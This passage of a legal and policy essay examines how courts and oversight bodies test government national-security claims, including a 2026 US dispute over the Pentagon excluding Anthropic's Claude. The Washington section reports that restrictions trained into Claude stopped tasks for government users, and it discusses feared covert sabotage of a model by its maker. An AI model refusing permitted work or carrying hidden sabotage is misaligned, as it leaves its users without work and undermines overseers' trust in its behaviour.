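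The air-raid reasoning would make an AI exemption easier to defend. A ministry could say that civilian inspectors might leak a weapon's secrets, and a judge who followed *U3* would not require it to show that a leak was likely. The claimant also fears an unlikely disaster, that an untested model might help someone attack a power grid. By the same logic, her evidence should not have to meet the ordinary standard of proof. But the court gives special respect to the minister's forecast, and the claimant has no intelligence service to advise her.

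### Subjects that courts refuse to judge

In September 2024 the British government concluded that Israel was not committed to complying with the law of war in Gaza, and suspended export licences for arms that might be used there. It exempted parts supplied to the international F-35 fighter programme, unless officials could identify them as destined for Israel. Israel buys F-35s and draws on the programme's shared pool of spare parts. Al-Haq, a Palestinian human rights organisation, challenged the exemption.

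*Al-Haq v Secretary of State for Business and Trade* (2025) resembles a dispute over an AI exemption more closely than the citizenship cases do, because ministers had exempted one category of military equipment from a general safeguard. The High Court observed that the claim faced "a high hurdle", since two ministers accountable to Parliament considered the exemption vital to British security. It refused permission to bring the claim.

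The judges declined to decide whether the exports breached the Geneva Conventions, the Genocide Convention or the Arms Trade Treaty. Parliament had not made the relevant treaty duties part of British law, and the judges regarded international relations and national security as matters for ministers. If ministers take a view on a disputed point of international law, the judges would ask at most whether that view was tenable, much as the German court did in the Ramstein case.

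The judges did examine the ministers' reasoning. Al-Haq could ask, in effect, why Britain had not arranged for the programme to stop supplying Israel while still supplying everyone else. The judges found that ministers could reasonably conclude that Britain could not order this alone and had no realistic prospect of persuading all its partners. This is close to the necessity stage of proportionality review, but the standard is weaker because the government only had to show that its answer was reasonable.

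In *Al-Haq v Secretary of State for Business and Trade* (2025), the Court of Appeal accepted that ministers could rationally conclude that the need to supply the F-35 spare parts pool would outweigh the risk of violations, however great, so nobody had to measure that risk. The court refused permission to appeal, mainly because ministers had deliberately acted outside their own export policy, so Al-Haq could not accuse them of misapplying it. *Court of Appeal refuses challenge to F-35 exports*, by the legal campaign group GLAN, calls the result a "shocking accountability gap". The phrase is partisan, but Al-Haq could not get a British court to decide whether the exports were lawful under the treaties. Someone who objected that an AI exemption broke a treaty would face the same obstacle in Britain.

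### What governments do after they lose

A ruling against the government does not always end the practice. After the Belmarsh judgment the detainees stayed in prison, because British judges can declare a statute incompatible with human rights but cannot strike it down. In March 2005 Parliament replaced the detention power, as the case note *A. v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2005) recounts. The new "control orders" imposed curfews and other restrictions on British and foreign suspects alike, so the government removed the discrimination against foreigners partly by restricting its own citizens.

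In April 2024 the CJEU held that Hungary's procedure for refusing PQ a residence permit was unlawful, and two years later it had to apply the same principles to the procedure for expelling him.

France was able to keep storing everyone's phone and internet records after the CJEU ruled against general storage in 2020. When the case returned to the Conseil d'État, which had asked for the ruling, the government urged it to disregard the ruling, arguing that the EU judges had exceeded their powers. In *French Data Network* (April 2021), the Conseil d'État refused, but it also held that the French constitution ranks above EU law in France. It would not apply an EU rule that left the constitution's security aims without effective protection.

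The judges then accepted that terrorism, espionage and other threats were serious enough to justify general storage for national security. They ordered the government to reassess the threat regularly and to end, within six months, general storage of traffic and location data for ordinary criminal investigations. They rejected targeted storage as impracticable, because police cannot know in advance who will commit a crime or where. Instead, they allowed investigators to order companies to preserve data already stored for national security. The CJEU ruled out this practice a year later in the Irish murder case.

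In October 2021 the French prime minister, citing a threat to national security, ordered companies to store everyone's traffic and location data for one year, and the government has renewed the order every year since. Each order is temporary, as the CJEU requires, yet the storage has continued without a break. Judges can review whether the threat persists, but because France expects terrorist attacks for the foreseeable future, they will nearly always find that it does.

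France's Conseil d'État found that the intelligence oversight commission's opinions had to be binding. In response, Parliament required the Conseil d'État to rule before surveillance begins whenever the prime minister overrides the commission, except in urgent cases. The 2020 ruling therefore gave the French public a reviewer with real power and a yearly decision to challenge, but it did not reduce the amount of their data that companies store.

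### Are judges right to defer?

The first argument for deference is expertise. Lord Reed explained in *U3* that intelligence officers know an informant's record and motives, and can judge whether an enemy has discovered a listening device. Judges lack that knowledge, and even former intelligence officials on the tribunal lose touch with current sources. This is a good reason to trust officers about a particular informant, but it does not apply to a question such as whether British suspects are as dangerous as foreign ones when the government itself says they are.

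Judges also defer to protect secrets, because ordering disclosure may expose a source. But closed hearings, summaries and public interest immunity exist to prevent this. Judges have found that secret files can contain less than the government implied, as in Bank Mellat and MediaOne.

The democratic argument for deference is that voters can remove a minister who gets a security decision wrong but cannot remove a judge. The think tank Policy Exchange praised the *Begum* judgment as a welcome affirmation of the limits of judicial power. The argument is strong for public choices that Parliament can debate, such as joining the F-35 programme. It is weaker for secret programmes, since Parliament cannot hold ministers to account for decisions it does not know about. Ministers also do not always give Parliament the reasons they later rely on in court. In *Bank Mellat*, the majority noted that the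 Treasury defended its order with a justification that ministers had not put to Parliament and that partly contradicted what they had told it.

The last argument concerns the harm that mistakes cause. Lord Reed cited the attacks on the Bataclan concert hall in Paris and the Manchester Arena, and warned that an error "could have catastrophic consequences". Overruling a correct forecast may lead to many deaths, while accepting a false one usually harms fewer people, and less visibly, for example by imprisoning a man without trial or dividing a family through expulsion. In the Belmarsh case Lord Bingham quoted an earlier judge's warning, which NZ Criminal Law's *Restraining executive power* (2004) reproduces, that there are constitutional dangers as much "in too little judicial activism as in too much".

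The argument that judges should defer because their mistakes could be catastrophic assumes that the security measure is the cautious choice. That is true of detaining a suspect, but an exemption from a safety law removes precautions, so a wrongly granted exemption could itself cause a disaster. A judge worried about catastrophic mistakes therefore has less reason to defer to a ministry that wants to skip safety tests.

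### Which questions judges will test

Judges are most willing to test a security measure when the public record lets them compare how the government treated different people or companies. They have compared foreign suspects with British ones, and Bank Mellat with other banks, and both times the government could not explain the difference in treatment. Such comparisons show whether a measure fits its purpose and whether it discriminates. Judges also test procedure closely, because it is their own area of expertise and they can decide whether someone had notice, reasons and a chance to reply without estimating any threat.

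Judges seldom contradict a government on whether a threat exists, how likely an attack is or how an ally will react. Lord Bingham accepted that there was an emergency, the Conseil d'État accepted that France faced a threat, and the High Court accepted the prediction of damage to NATO. MediaOne won on the substance of the government's security claim partly because the judges read the file themselves and found almost nothing in it.

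A dispute over an AI exemption would involve both forecasts and questions of fit. Judges would probably accept the ministry's forecast of whether an enemy could learn a weapon's weaknesses from an inspector's report. Whether a supplier should be free to leave a dangerous model poorly protected because its customer is an army is a question of fit. A thief could do the same harm with a copy of a civilian model, so a judge could ask, without seeing any secret file, why the law requires protection only for the civilian one.

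## What happened when US courts tested necessity in a dispute over military AI?

In March 2026 the Pentagon excluded the AI company Anthropic from its supply chain, after the company refused to let the armed forces use its model for every lawful purpose. The two statutes behind the exclusion required a written finding that it was necessary and that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available. The judges' task was therefore close to the necessity stage of proportionality review. A court in California ruled for the company in August, and an appeals court in Washington ruled for the government four weeks later.

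### What American judges use instead of proportionality

American constitutional law has no general proportionality test. Judges first classify the right or group that a law affects, and that classification largely determines how strictly they review the law. Laws that restrict speech because of its content, or classify people by race, get strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Laws that treat men and women differently get intermediate scrutiny. Most other laws get rational basis review, which requires only a plausible reason.

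If someone challenged a military exemption from AI safety rules, a court would probably apply rational basis review. The challenger could not easily claim a right to state protection either. In *DeShaney v. Winnebago County* (1989), where social workers had left a small boy with a father they knew was beating him, the Supreme Court held that the Constitution generally does not require the state to protect people from private violence.

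Legal challenges involving national security face further obstacles. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Navy had refused a security clearance to a worker at a submarine base and dismissed him. The Supreme Court held that the board that hears federal employees' appeals could not review the reasons for the refusal. It added that courts are reluctant to intrude on military and security matters "unless Congress specifically has provided otherwise". That exception matters in the Anthropic cases because Congress had limited the Pentagon's power to exclude suppliers.

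*Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010) concerned people who wanted to teach the Kurdistan Workers' Party, which the United States lists as a terrorist organisation, how to settle disputes peacefully under international law. A statute made such training a crime. The Supreme Court applied a demanding standard because the statute restricted speech, but it accepted the government's prediction that even peaceful help would free resources for violence, without requiring hard evidence. It also wrote that security concerns do not justify "abdication of the judicial role". Both sides in later cases quote the ruling.

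Many claimants never get a court to test necessity. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), lawyers, journalists and campaigners challenged a law that allowed surveillance of foreigners abroad, because they often spoke to likely targets. The Supreme Court dismissed the case by five votes to four because the challengers could not show that interception of their own messages was "certainly impending". The European Court of Human Rights had relaxed this requirement for secret surveillance in 1978.

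Finally, the state secrets privilege lets the government withhold evidence. It rests mainly on *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), in which three widows sued over the crash of a military aircraft that was testing secret equipment. The Supreme Court let the Air Force withhold the accident report without showing it to a judge. When the families obtained the report decades later, they said it described poor maintenance and revealed no secrets. Privileged evidence is excluded from the case, and a judge may dismiss the claim if the parties cannot argue it without the secret. Under the EU court's *Bukla* ruling, by contrast, a government that withholds its grounds cannot rely on them.

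### An imported standard for signals intelligence

American security law does use the European terms "necessary" and "proportionate" in its rules on signals intelligence, meaning the interception of communications and other electronic signals. Under Executive Order 14086, which President Biden signed in October 2022, an agency may collect signals only after determining that this is necessary to advance an approved intelligence priority, and only in a way that is proportionate to that priority. It must consider less intrusive sources, and may collect in bulk only if targeted collection could not reasonably obtain the information.

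The order exists because American companies needed data from Europe. In 2020 the CJEU struck down the arrangement under which companies sent personal data to the United States, because American surveillance was not limited to what was strictly necessary and Europeans had no effective remedy. The order therefore lets Europeans complain to an official in the intelligence services and then to a new Data Protection Review Court, whose judges the attorney general appoints. Complainants never learn whether they were under surveillance. They receive a standard reply that the review either found no violation or ordered a remedy.

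The European Commission accepted these arrangements in July 2023, and Philippe Latombe, a member of the French parliament, asked the EU's General Court to annul the decision. In *Latombe v Commission* (September 2025), the General Court refused. It found the new review court independent enough, and held that bulk collection needs no prior approval from a court if a court can review it afterwards. Four years earlier, the European Court of Human Rights had required Britain to have bulk collection independently approved in advance. The General Court assessed the arrangements as they stood in 2023, before later changes to American oversight bodies. Latombe appealed to the CJEU in October 2025.

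The order would apply if an agency ran a frontier model over intercepted messages. It does not govern how anyone builds, tests or secures the model, and its necessity test is less strict than the European one because it does not require signals intelligence to be the only means available. US judges examined necessity more closely in the Anthropic cases.

### The quarrel over "all lawful uses"

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024, and the Pentagon had given the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace its usage restrictions with a clause allowing "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of the restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

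Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. The Pentagon argued that the armed forces obey the law and that a supplier should have no veto over lawful operations. At a meeting on 24 February, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable" but said that other suppliers had never raised them.

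At that meeting Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could deal commercially with Anthropic. A few days later the Pentagon issued formal exclusions under two statutes, which led to separate lawsuits.

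| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct that creates it | Sabotage, malicious insertion of unwanted functions, or other subversion of a national security system | The same kinds of sabotage and insertion, extracting data, or other manipulation of an information technology product |
| Necessity | Exclusion must be "necessary to protect national security by reducing supply chain risk" | The same words |
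| Milder measures | "Less intrusive measures are not reasonably available" | The same words |
| Hearing the supplier | The statute does not provide for a hearing beforehand | Notice and a chance to respond beforehand, unless an urgent security interest requires immediate action |
| Court | Federal district court | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit |

This necessity test is weaker than the European one. The government can reject a milder measure that exists but is not "reasonably available". The Secretary makes the finding himself, and judges reviewing an agency's decision normally ask only whether it was arbitrary or contrary to law. Neither statute requires him to weigh the gain in security against the harm to the supplier.

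### California

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California suspended the measures in March and issued her final ruling on 27 August. That ruling, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), covered the exclusion under § 3252 and the two announcements of 27 February.

In his papers, Hegseth repeated the statutory language that less intrusive measures were not reasonably available, but he never named such a measure or explained why it would fail. The statute also requires the Secretary to discuss the alternatives he considered in what he gives congressional committees, but his six identical letters to Congress did not discuss any. Judge Lin concluded that he had recited the finding without making it. The government argued that the omission was harmless because Hegseth was committed to his decision and Congress had asked for nothing more. Lin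 replied that he might have changed his mind with fuller information.

The Pentagon also had an obvious milder option, which was to stop buying Claude. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it switch suppliers. The government objected that Claude might still reach its systems through a subcontractor. Judge Lin noted that the Pentagon had not given this reason when it made the decision, and that ordinary purchasing rules appeared to deal with risky subcontractors. An essay in Lawfare, an American publication on security law, likewise argued that the Pentagon could have told its main contractors on particular projects not to use Anthropic.

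Judge Lin then examined the Pentagon's analysis of the danger, which consisted entirely of a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, the under secretary who was negotiating with Anthropic. He warned that the company could disable or alter Claude in the middle of a military operation. Anthropic gave undisputed evidence that it cannot reach a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and that the Pentagon tests each new version before use. The government then argued instead that Anthropic might secretly corrupt a future version. Judge Lin noted that the government had offered no evidence that the Pentagon's tests would miss such tampering, and that many other defence suppliers could attempt it too; Anthropic differed from them in having quarrelled with the Pentagon in public.

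The government's conduct was also hard to reconcile with its fear that Anthropic might commit sabotage. Hegseth had threatened to force the company to keep supplying its product. On 4 March, after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. By spring, agencies were discussing and starting to use Mythos, a newer Anthropic model. British judges had reasoned in the same way in the Belmarsh and Bank Mellat cases.

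Judge Lin held that the measures also violated the Constitution. She found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, which the First Amendment forbids. The government had argued that the case concerned a contract, not speech, and that the Pentagon would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused without criticizing it publicly. Even under a more deferential test for government contractors, the ban went far beyond any security need, because it covered agencies with no security work, such as the housing finance regulator. The government did not defend Hegseth's order to the military's other business partners.

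Judge Lin also found a breach of due process, because Anthropic had no chance to correct the Pentagon's misunderstanding of its technology before the punishment began. She relied on a D.C. Circuit ruling from nine days earlier, which held that the Pentagon had to notify Hesai, a Chinese technology company, before labelling it a "Chinese military company". She cancelled the designation but left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

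Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argued against the judge's decision on behalf of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supported the government in court. He agreed that the government cannot end judicial review by invoking "national security", but thought the judge had given too little weight to the uncertainty created when the supplier of an essential system reserves control over lawful military uses. Commanders planning an operation do need to know that their tools will work, and testing a model before installation may not reveal how it will respond to an unanticipated request. The concern would have been stronger if the Pentagon had documented it and explained why testing could not address it.

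### Washington

The D.C. Circuit, which heard the challenge under § 4713, had refused in April to suspend the exclusion. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary and docket, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges compared a contained financial risk to one company with "judicial management of how, and through whom" the Pentagon obtains AI during an active conflict.

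At the hearing in May, Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, argued that Hegseth had a legal duty to seek less intrusive measures and could have stopped buying Claude, as Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reported. On 25 September the court rejected the company's challenge by two votes to one, allowing the Pentagon to end its use of Claude completely.

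In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), a D.C. Circuit majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that continuing to use Claude was a risk of the kind the statute covers. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, joined by Judge Neomi Rao. Anthropic admitted that it builds restrictions into Claude, and these had more than once stopped the model from doing tasks for government users. A dispute had also arisen over whether the contract barred the use of Claude in a military operation abroad, which left the Pentagon unsure "whether Claude would perform as needed and intended".

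Judge Lin had read similar facts differently. In the record before her, the refusals came from the commercial version of Claude, which a public health agency was using, and Anthropic had worked with the agency to fix the problem. Michael said that, in a conversation with a software supplier, an unnamed Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in the operation. Judge Lin noted that nobody at Anthropic had tried to stop it, and that Amodei had told the Pentagon he had no objection.

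The majority also rejected the constitutional claims. It concluded that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term the Pentagon considered essential, not because the company favoured regulating AI. It held that the Pentagon had satisfied due process by promptly telling Anthropic of the exclusion and the reasons for it, and then giving the company a fair opportunity to contest them.

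Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. According to the Clearinghouse's summary, she argued that Anthropic "did fall within" the statute's definition of a supply chain risk. That would be a reason to agree with the majority on the statute, so the summary is probably missing a "not".

Critics focused on the definition of the risk. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objected that the judges had relied on a dictionary for key parts of the ruling, when Congress's own words described different threats. CCIA, a technology industry association that had supported Anthropic in the case, warned in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling made contractors' position less certain.

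On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility or bad motive, and that he had skipped the notice Congress required, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree to a rehearing, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive.

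### Why the same words led to two results

The rulings differ partly because the courts had different actions and facts before them. Judge Lin was reviewing the exclusion, a government-wide ban, and a boycott that the government would not defend. The D.C. Circuit was reviewing only the exclusion under § 4713. By the time the D.C. Circuit ruled, the Pentagon had also decided on a request to reconsider, so the company had received more of a hearing than it had in March.

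The more important difference is how the judges understood the risk. Judge Lin took § 3252 to be about covert sabotage. If that is the danger, the Pentagon has several milder ways to deal with it, such as testing each version, checking installed copies or refusing updates. The D.C. Circuit accepted that the danger under § 4713 included a model that might not do what the military asks because its maker trained it to refuse. Tests could reduce that danger, but the maker would still decide how to train the next version, so a complete break starts to look necessary. Peter Lerche described this problem of broadly defined purposes.

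The statutes' wording could support either reading. "Any person" is broader than "an adversary", and "manipulate" is arguably broader than "subvert". But both definitions begin with sabotage and malicious interference, which fits Judge Lin's reading better because Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly in a contract. The D.C. Circuit's reading better matches how AI models work, since a restriction that a company trains into a model can disable a function as effectively as hidden code.

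The California ruling suggests that the most useful requirement in a necessity test for AI is the least prominent one, the duty to discuss alternatives in a letter to Congress. The Pentagon could quickly produce the sentence about less intrusive measures. Michael finished his analysis one business day after Hegseth's announcement, and the formal designation followed a day later. The duty to discuss alternatives was harder to satisfy with stock language, and it gave Judge Lin a specific gap to point to. Without the written conditions, the government could have argued from *Egan* that the judges had nothing to review. The Washington ruling shows that such conditions do little if judges accept a broad account of the risk before they ask what is necessary to reduce it.

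### Excluding a supplier and exempting an army

Anthropic had advantages in these cases that someone challenging a security exemption would lack. The government had named the company and threatened billions of dollars of its revenue, so Anthropic clearly had standing to sue. Congress had written a necessity test into the statutes, and the government had publicly filed the entire record of its decision. An exemption names no particular company and usually comes with no necessity test, and the evidence about the systems it covers is likely to be secret.

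The dispute also differs from a challenge to a security exemption because the Pentagon had placed a burden on a company, which used the necessity test to resist it. A security exemption removes burdens, so the companies it covers have no reason to challenge it. A rival developer that still had to follow the safety rules might claim unequal treatment, but American judges would ask only whether Congress had a rational basis for the difference.

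Neither court decided whether Claude was safe enough for autonomous weapons, or what limits the law should place on AI surveillance. Judge Lin cited the Pentagon's practice of testing each model before use as one reason why excluding Anthropic was unnecessary. The Pentagon runs those tests under its own rules and the president's, including NSPM-11, and no general AI safety statute would let a court order better tests.

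## What have surveillance oversight bodies achieved?

Judge Lin could test the Pentagon's reasons for excluding Anthropic because the government had made them public. Intelligence services seldom have to publish theirs. Most democracies instead appoint a commissioner, court or committee to read the secret files on the public's behalf. European judges require states to provide this kind of independent supervision. Anyone who wanted an outsider to check a secret military AI model would probably turn to these bodies first. They have stopped some unlawful surveillance and exposed more, but agencies have misled them and governments have weakened some of them.

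### Who can stop an operation

| Body | When it acts | Can it stop an operation? | What it sees | Technical expertise | Members |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investigatory Powers Commissioner (UK) | Before, by approving warrants, and after, by inspecting | Yes, by refusing a warrant | Secret files | Six part-time advisers | Senior judges |
| Investigatory Powers Tribunal (UK) | After a complaint | Yes, and it can award damages | Secret files, in closed hearings | Can ask the Commissioner for help | Judges and senior lawyers |
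| TIB (Netherlands) | Before | Yes | The services' requests | One technical member | Three, mostly with judicial experience |
| CTIVD (Netherlands) | During and after | In some matters | The services' own systems | Technical staff | Parliament's nominees |
| Independent Control Council (Germany) | Before and after | Yes | Files of the foreign intelligence service | Technical staff | Former senior federal judges |
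| NSIRA (Canada) | After | No | Everything except cabinet secrets | Technical staff | Government appointees |
| Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (US) | Before | Yes | What the government submits | Outside advisers in some cases | Federal judges |
| Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (US) | Mostly after | No | Classified counterterrorism programmes | A small staff | The president's nominees |

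A Dutch dispute shows how much it matters whether an oversight body's decisions are binding. In 2020 the CTIVD, which supervises the two Dutch intelligence services, concluded that they were unlawfully keeping large datasets they had obtained by hacking. Most of the people in the data were of no interest to the services. The ministers disagreed, and the services kept the data, because the CTIVD branch that reached this conclusion could only advise. Bits of Freedom, a digital rights group, then complained to the CTIVD's complaints branch, whose decisions are binding. In 2022 that branch ordered the services to destroy five datasets.

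The other Dutch body, the TIB, rules on the most intrusive operations before they begin. In its early years it blocked a few percent of requests, including some to tap internet cables that it thought were not targeted enough. The services complained that this hampered their work against foreign hackers. A temporary law that took effect in July 2024 moved part of the control from the TIB to the CTIVD, which supervises operations while they run. Bert Hubert, the TIB's technical member, had resigned in 2022 over the plan because it would end much of his work assessing technical risks in advance. The change was reasonable in that a hacking operation can change direction within hours and the CTIVD gained binding powers over the operations it took on, but it also reduced the role of a body that had been refusing requests.

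By contrast, Germany strengthened oversight after its Constitutional Court ruled in 2020 that the law on the foreign intelligence service's surveillance abroad was unconstitutional. The Independent Control Council began work in January 2022. Its six judicial members must have served on one of two top federal courts, and surveillance orders they find unlawful lapse. This is a large improvement on the previous arrangements. However, the Council answers mainly to a parliamentary panel that meets in secret, so outsiders know little about how often it rejects orders. Lawmakers also limited it to overseeing the foreign intelligence service, which excludes interception by the armed forces. That is a serious gap if the Council is ever to check military AI.

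### What a refusal rate can show

Britain publishes the most detailed figures. In 2024 its judicial commissioners, the judges who work under the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, refused 13 applications, according to the *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025). They refused nine of the 6,095 applications to intercept particular people's communications or hack particular devices, or about one in 680. They approved all 80 warrants for bulk interception, bulk hacking and bulk collection of communications data.

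A sceptic would call so few refusals a rubber stamp, while an official would say that agencies have learned which applications will pass. The number of refusals alone cannot show who is right. The same report also records that judges asked for more information in 93 cases, about seven for each outright refusal. These requests usually led to a better application, and in most cases the applicant supplied enough information or rewrote the application until a judge could approve it.

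The refusal rate of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court is also disputed as a measure of its scrutiny. The court hears applications in secret, usually from the government alone, and refused 11 of more than 33,900 between 1979 and 2012. After the Snowden disclosures, its presiding judge, Reggie Walton, told the Senate that the court's questions had led to substantial changes in 24.4 percent of applications over three months in 2013.

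Both sets of figures show that judges read the applications, but not whether the surveillance they approved was necessary. To find that out, someone would have to compare approved warrants with what they produced, as French law now requires when the intelligence services ask to renew authorisation for an algorithm. Having two judges review the same application separately would also help, because it would show how much the outcome depends on the judge.

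The number of approvals also does not show how much each one permits. Under one American programme, the court approves the general rules once a year and the intelligence agencies choose the targets. In 2023 they chose more than 250,000 foreigners abroad, and no judge reviewed each choice individually.

Inspection figures are just as hard to interpret. IPCO carried out 393 inspections in 2024 across about 600 public authorities, and the intelligence agencies reported more errors than the year before. The increase may reflect worse conduct or more honest reporting by staff.

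### What they have found afterwards

Bodies that look back at finished operations have made some of the clearest findings, because they can compare what officials said with what happened.

Between 2006 and 2018, MI5 and the police repeatedly obtained the call records of Vincent Kearney, a BBC journalist in Northern Ireland, to identify his sources. In July 2026 the Investigatory Powers Tribunal awarded him £20,000, half from MI5 and half from the Northern Irish police (Ponsford, 2026, *MI5 and police illegally grabbed journalist's call records to find sources*). The agencies had admitted breaking the law, but the Tribunal also held that the access was disproportionate, partly because the agencies had not adequately considered alternatives (the law firm RPC, 2026, *Take 10*). Considering alternatives is part of the necessity stage of proportionality review, which judges with access to secret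 files applied here to a security service. But the ruling came eight years after the last intrusion and twenty years after the first.

In the United States, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board applied something close to a necessity test to an entire programme, the National Security Agency's collection of records of nearly all Americans' phone calls. The board, which could read the classified files, reported in 2014 that the programme lacked a sound legal basis. It found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the records had made a concrete difference to a terrorism investigation. The board could not issue binding orders, but Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015. By contrast, in July 2014 the board judged another surveillance programme, which targets foreigners abroad, to be valuable and largely lawful.

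Canada's National Security and Intelligence Review Agency (NSIRA) can examine the security work of any federal department, including the armed forces. In one early review it found that the Canadian Security Intelligence Service had used location data without a warrant and risked breaching the constitution. NSIRA is legally entitled to almost all information, but its access is weak in practice. It complained for years that the country's electronic spying agency was slow to hand over information and would not let reviewers search its systems directly. The power to block operations belongs to a separate official, the Intelligence Commissioner, who must approve certain activities before they start. The broadcaster CJME reports that the current commissioner, Simon Noël, issued 14 decisions in 2025, the most in any year since the office began. In his office's *2025 Annual Report*, he argues that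 these decisions give Canadians a clearer view of what the agencies do.

### MI5's false evidence

In June 2020 MI5's head of communications told Daniel De Simone, a BBC journalist, that a violent right-wing extremist was an MI5 informant. This broke with MI5's policy of neither confirming nor denying who works for it. In late 2021 De Simone prepared a programme that would report that the man, known in court as X, had abused two partners and had told one of them, known as Beth, that he worked for MI5, to terrorise and control her.

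The government went to court in early 2022 to stop the BBC from naming X. A senior officer, Witness A, testified that MI5 had kept to its policy in all its dealings with De Simone. When the special advocates representing the BBC's interests in closed hearings questioned this, MI5 repeated the claim and added detail. The judges allowed the BBC to report the story but not to identify X. Beth then sued MI5 in the Investigatory Powers Tribunal. MI5 relied on the same false statement there, and again when she challenged one of the Tribunal's rulings in the High Court.

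MI5 also misled the Commissioner, twice wrongly assuring his office that it had followed the policy. The office then rewrote a critical draft report in MI5's favour, according to a BBC investigation described in Computer Weekly's *Watching the watchers*.

The deception became known only because De Simone found his notes and recordings of the 2020 conversations. MI5 and the Attorney General apologised in January 2025. MI5 then commissioned two investigations, one internal and one by a former senior government lawyer. Both concluded that nobody had meant to mislead the courts.

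The High Court found serious procedural deficiencies in both investigations and said that nobody could yet rely on their conclusions, according to *HM Attorney General v BBC* (2025), its summary of the 2 July ruling. MI5 had also explained itself piecemeal, and only after the court repeatedly intervened. BBC News' *Judges order 'robust' inquiry into MI5 false evidence* quotes the judges' impression that the facts "have had to be extracted from, not volunteered by, MI5". The judges asked for a new investigation under the Commissioner's authority and postponed a decision on contempt of court, which can cover false statements to judges.

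Four weeks later the Tribunal gave its own ruling on the affair. Its president called for unannounced inspections in future cases to test whether public bodies are telling the truth, according to the Centre for Women's Justice's *CWJ response to Investigatory Powers Tribunal's judgment on MI5's false evidence* (2025), by Beth's lawyers.

Sir John Goldring, the deputy commissioner, led the new investigation. By December 2025 he had obtained a great many documents that neither the High Court nor the Tribunal had seen, as the Commissioner told the Attorney General in IPCO's *Investigation into the provision of false evidence to the High Court* (2025). His findings appeared in July 2026, in summary form in IPCO's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner publishes report into Agent X Investigation* (2026):

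- Nobody had properly authorised the disclosure to De Simone. The officer who made it knew throughout what he had done and did not report it, and others in MI5 also knew.
- MI5's own file on X contained evidence that should have prompted questions.
- Officers failed in their duty of candour, which obliges them to tell the court the whole relevant truth. MI5's lawyers had assumed that everyone who contributed to the statements understood this duty, and had not explained it.

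The Commissioner, Sir Brian Leveson, called the findings extremely serious. ABC News' *UK intelligence watchdog raps MI5 for lying to courts* (2026) reports that the Home Secretary, Shabana Mahmood, promised "urgent action" to strengthen oversight, and that MI5 had already apologised to Beth and paid her compensation.

On 3 November 2026 the High Court decided that it would not be in the public interest to bring contempt proceedings against MI5, its director general or any officer. It left open the possibility of the police passing evidence of a crime to prosecutors (The Straits Times' *UK spy agency MI5 will not face contempt case for misleading evidence* (2026)).

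In *Spies and judges*, the legal commentator David Allen Green attacks the judges' reasoning. They said that a fine would divert money from fighting terrorism, but Green points out that courts routinely fine water companies that could have spent the money on preventing pollution. The judges also doubted that they were well placed to test the evidence, which Green regards as their job. He accepts their point that a court cannot simply adopt another investigator's disputed findings. His criticism of the argument against a fine is persuasive, since every public body could make the same excuse. The ruling also gives prosecutors, who must consider the public interest, a reason to do nothing.

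The affair weakens the case that secret procedures can replace open ones. A senior court, the special advocates, the Tribunal and the Commissioner all missed the error in MI5's statement because they relied on MI5's account. The Commissioner's office did better when it could look for itself. Its 2022 inspection found significant failings in how MI5 had handled X and required immediate changes. Goldring, who could demand documents, got much closer to the truth than the earlier hearings had, but he knew what to look for because a journalist had kept recordings.

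Judges in the United States and Canada have also received incomplete applications. The US surveillance court approved four applications to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors and omissions in them, which the court had not noticed. In Canada, a federal judge ruled in 2020 that the security service had failed to disclose that some information behind its warrant applications probably came from illegal activity. The National Security and Intelligence Review Agency's 2022 review of the matter, *Rebuilding Trust*, recommended reforms at both the service and the Canadian Justice Department.

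When an agency does disclose a problem, a secret court can act on it. In 2011 the US government told the surveillance court that one NSA programme was also collecting domestic messages. Judge John Bates found that the programme collected tens of thousands of these a year and held that the NSA's handling of them was unconstitutional. The agency changed its rules and later deleted the older data.

### Who controls the overseers

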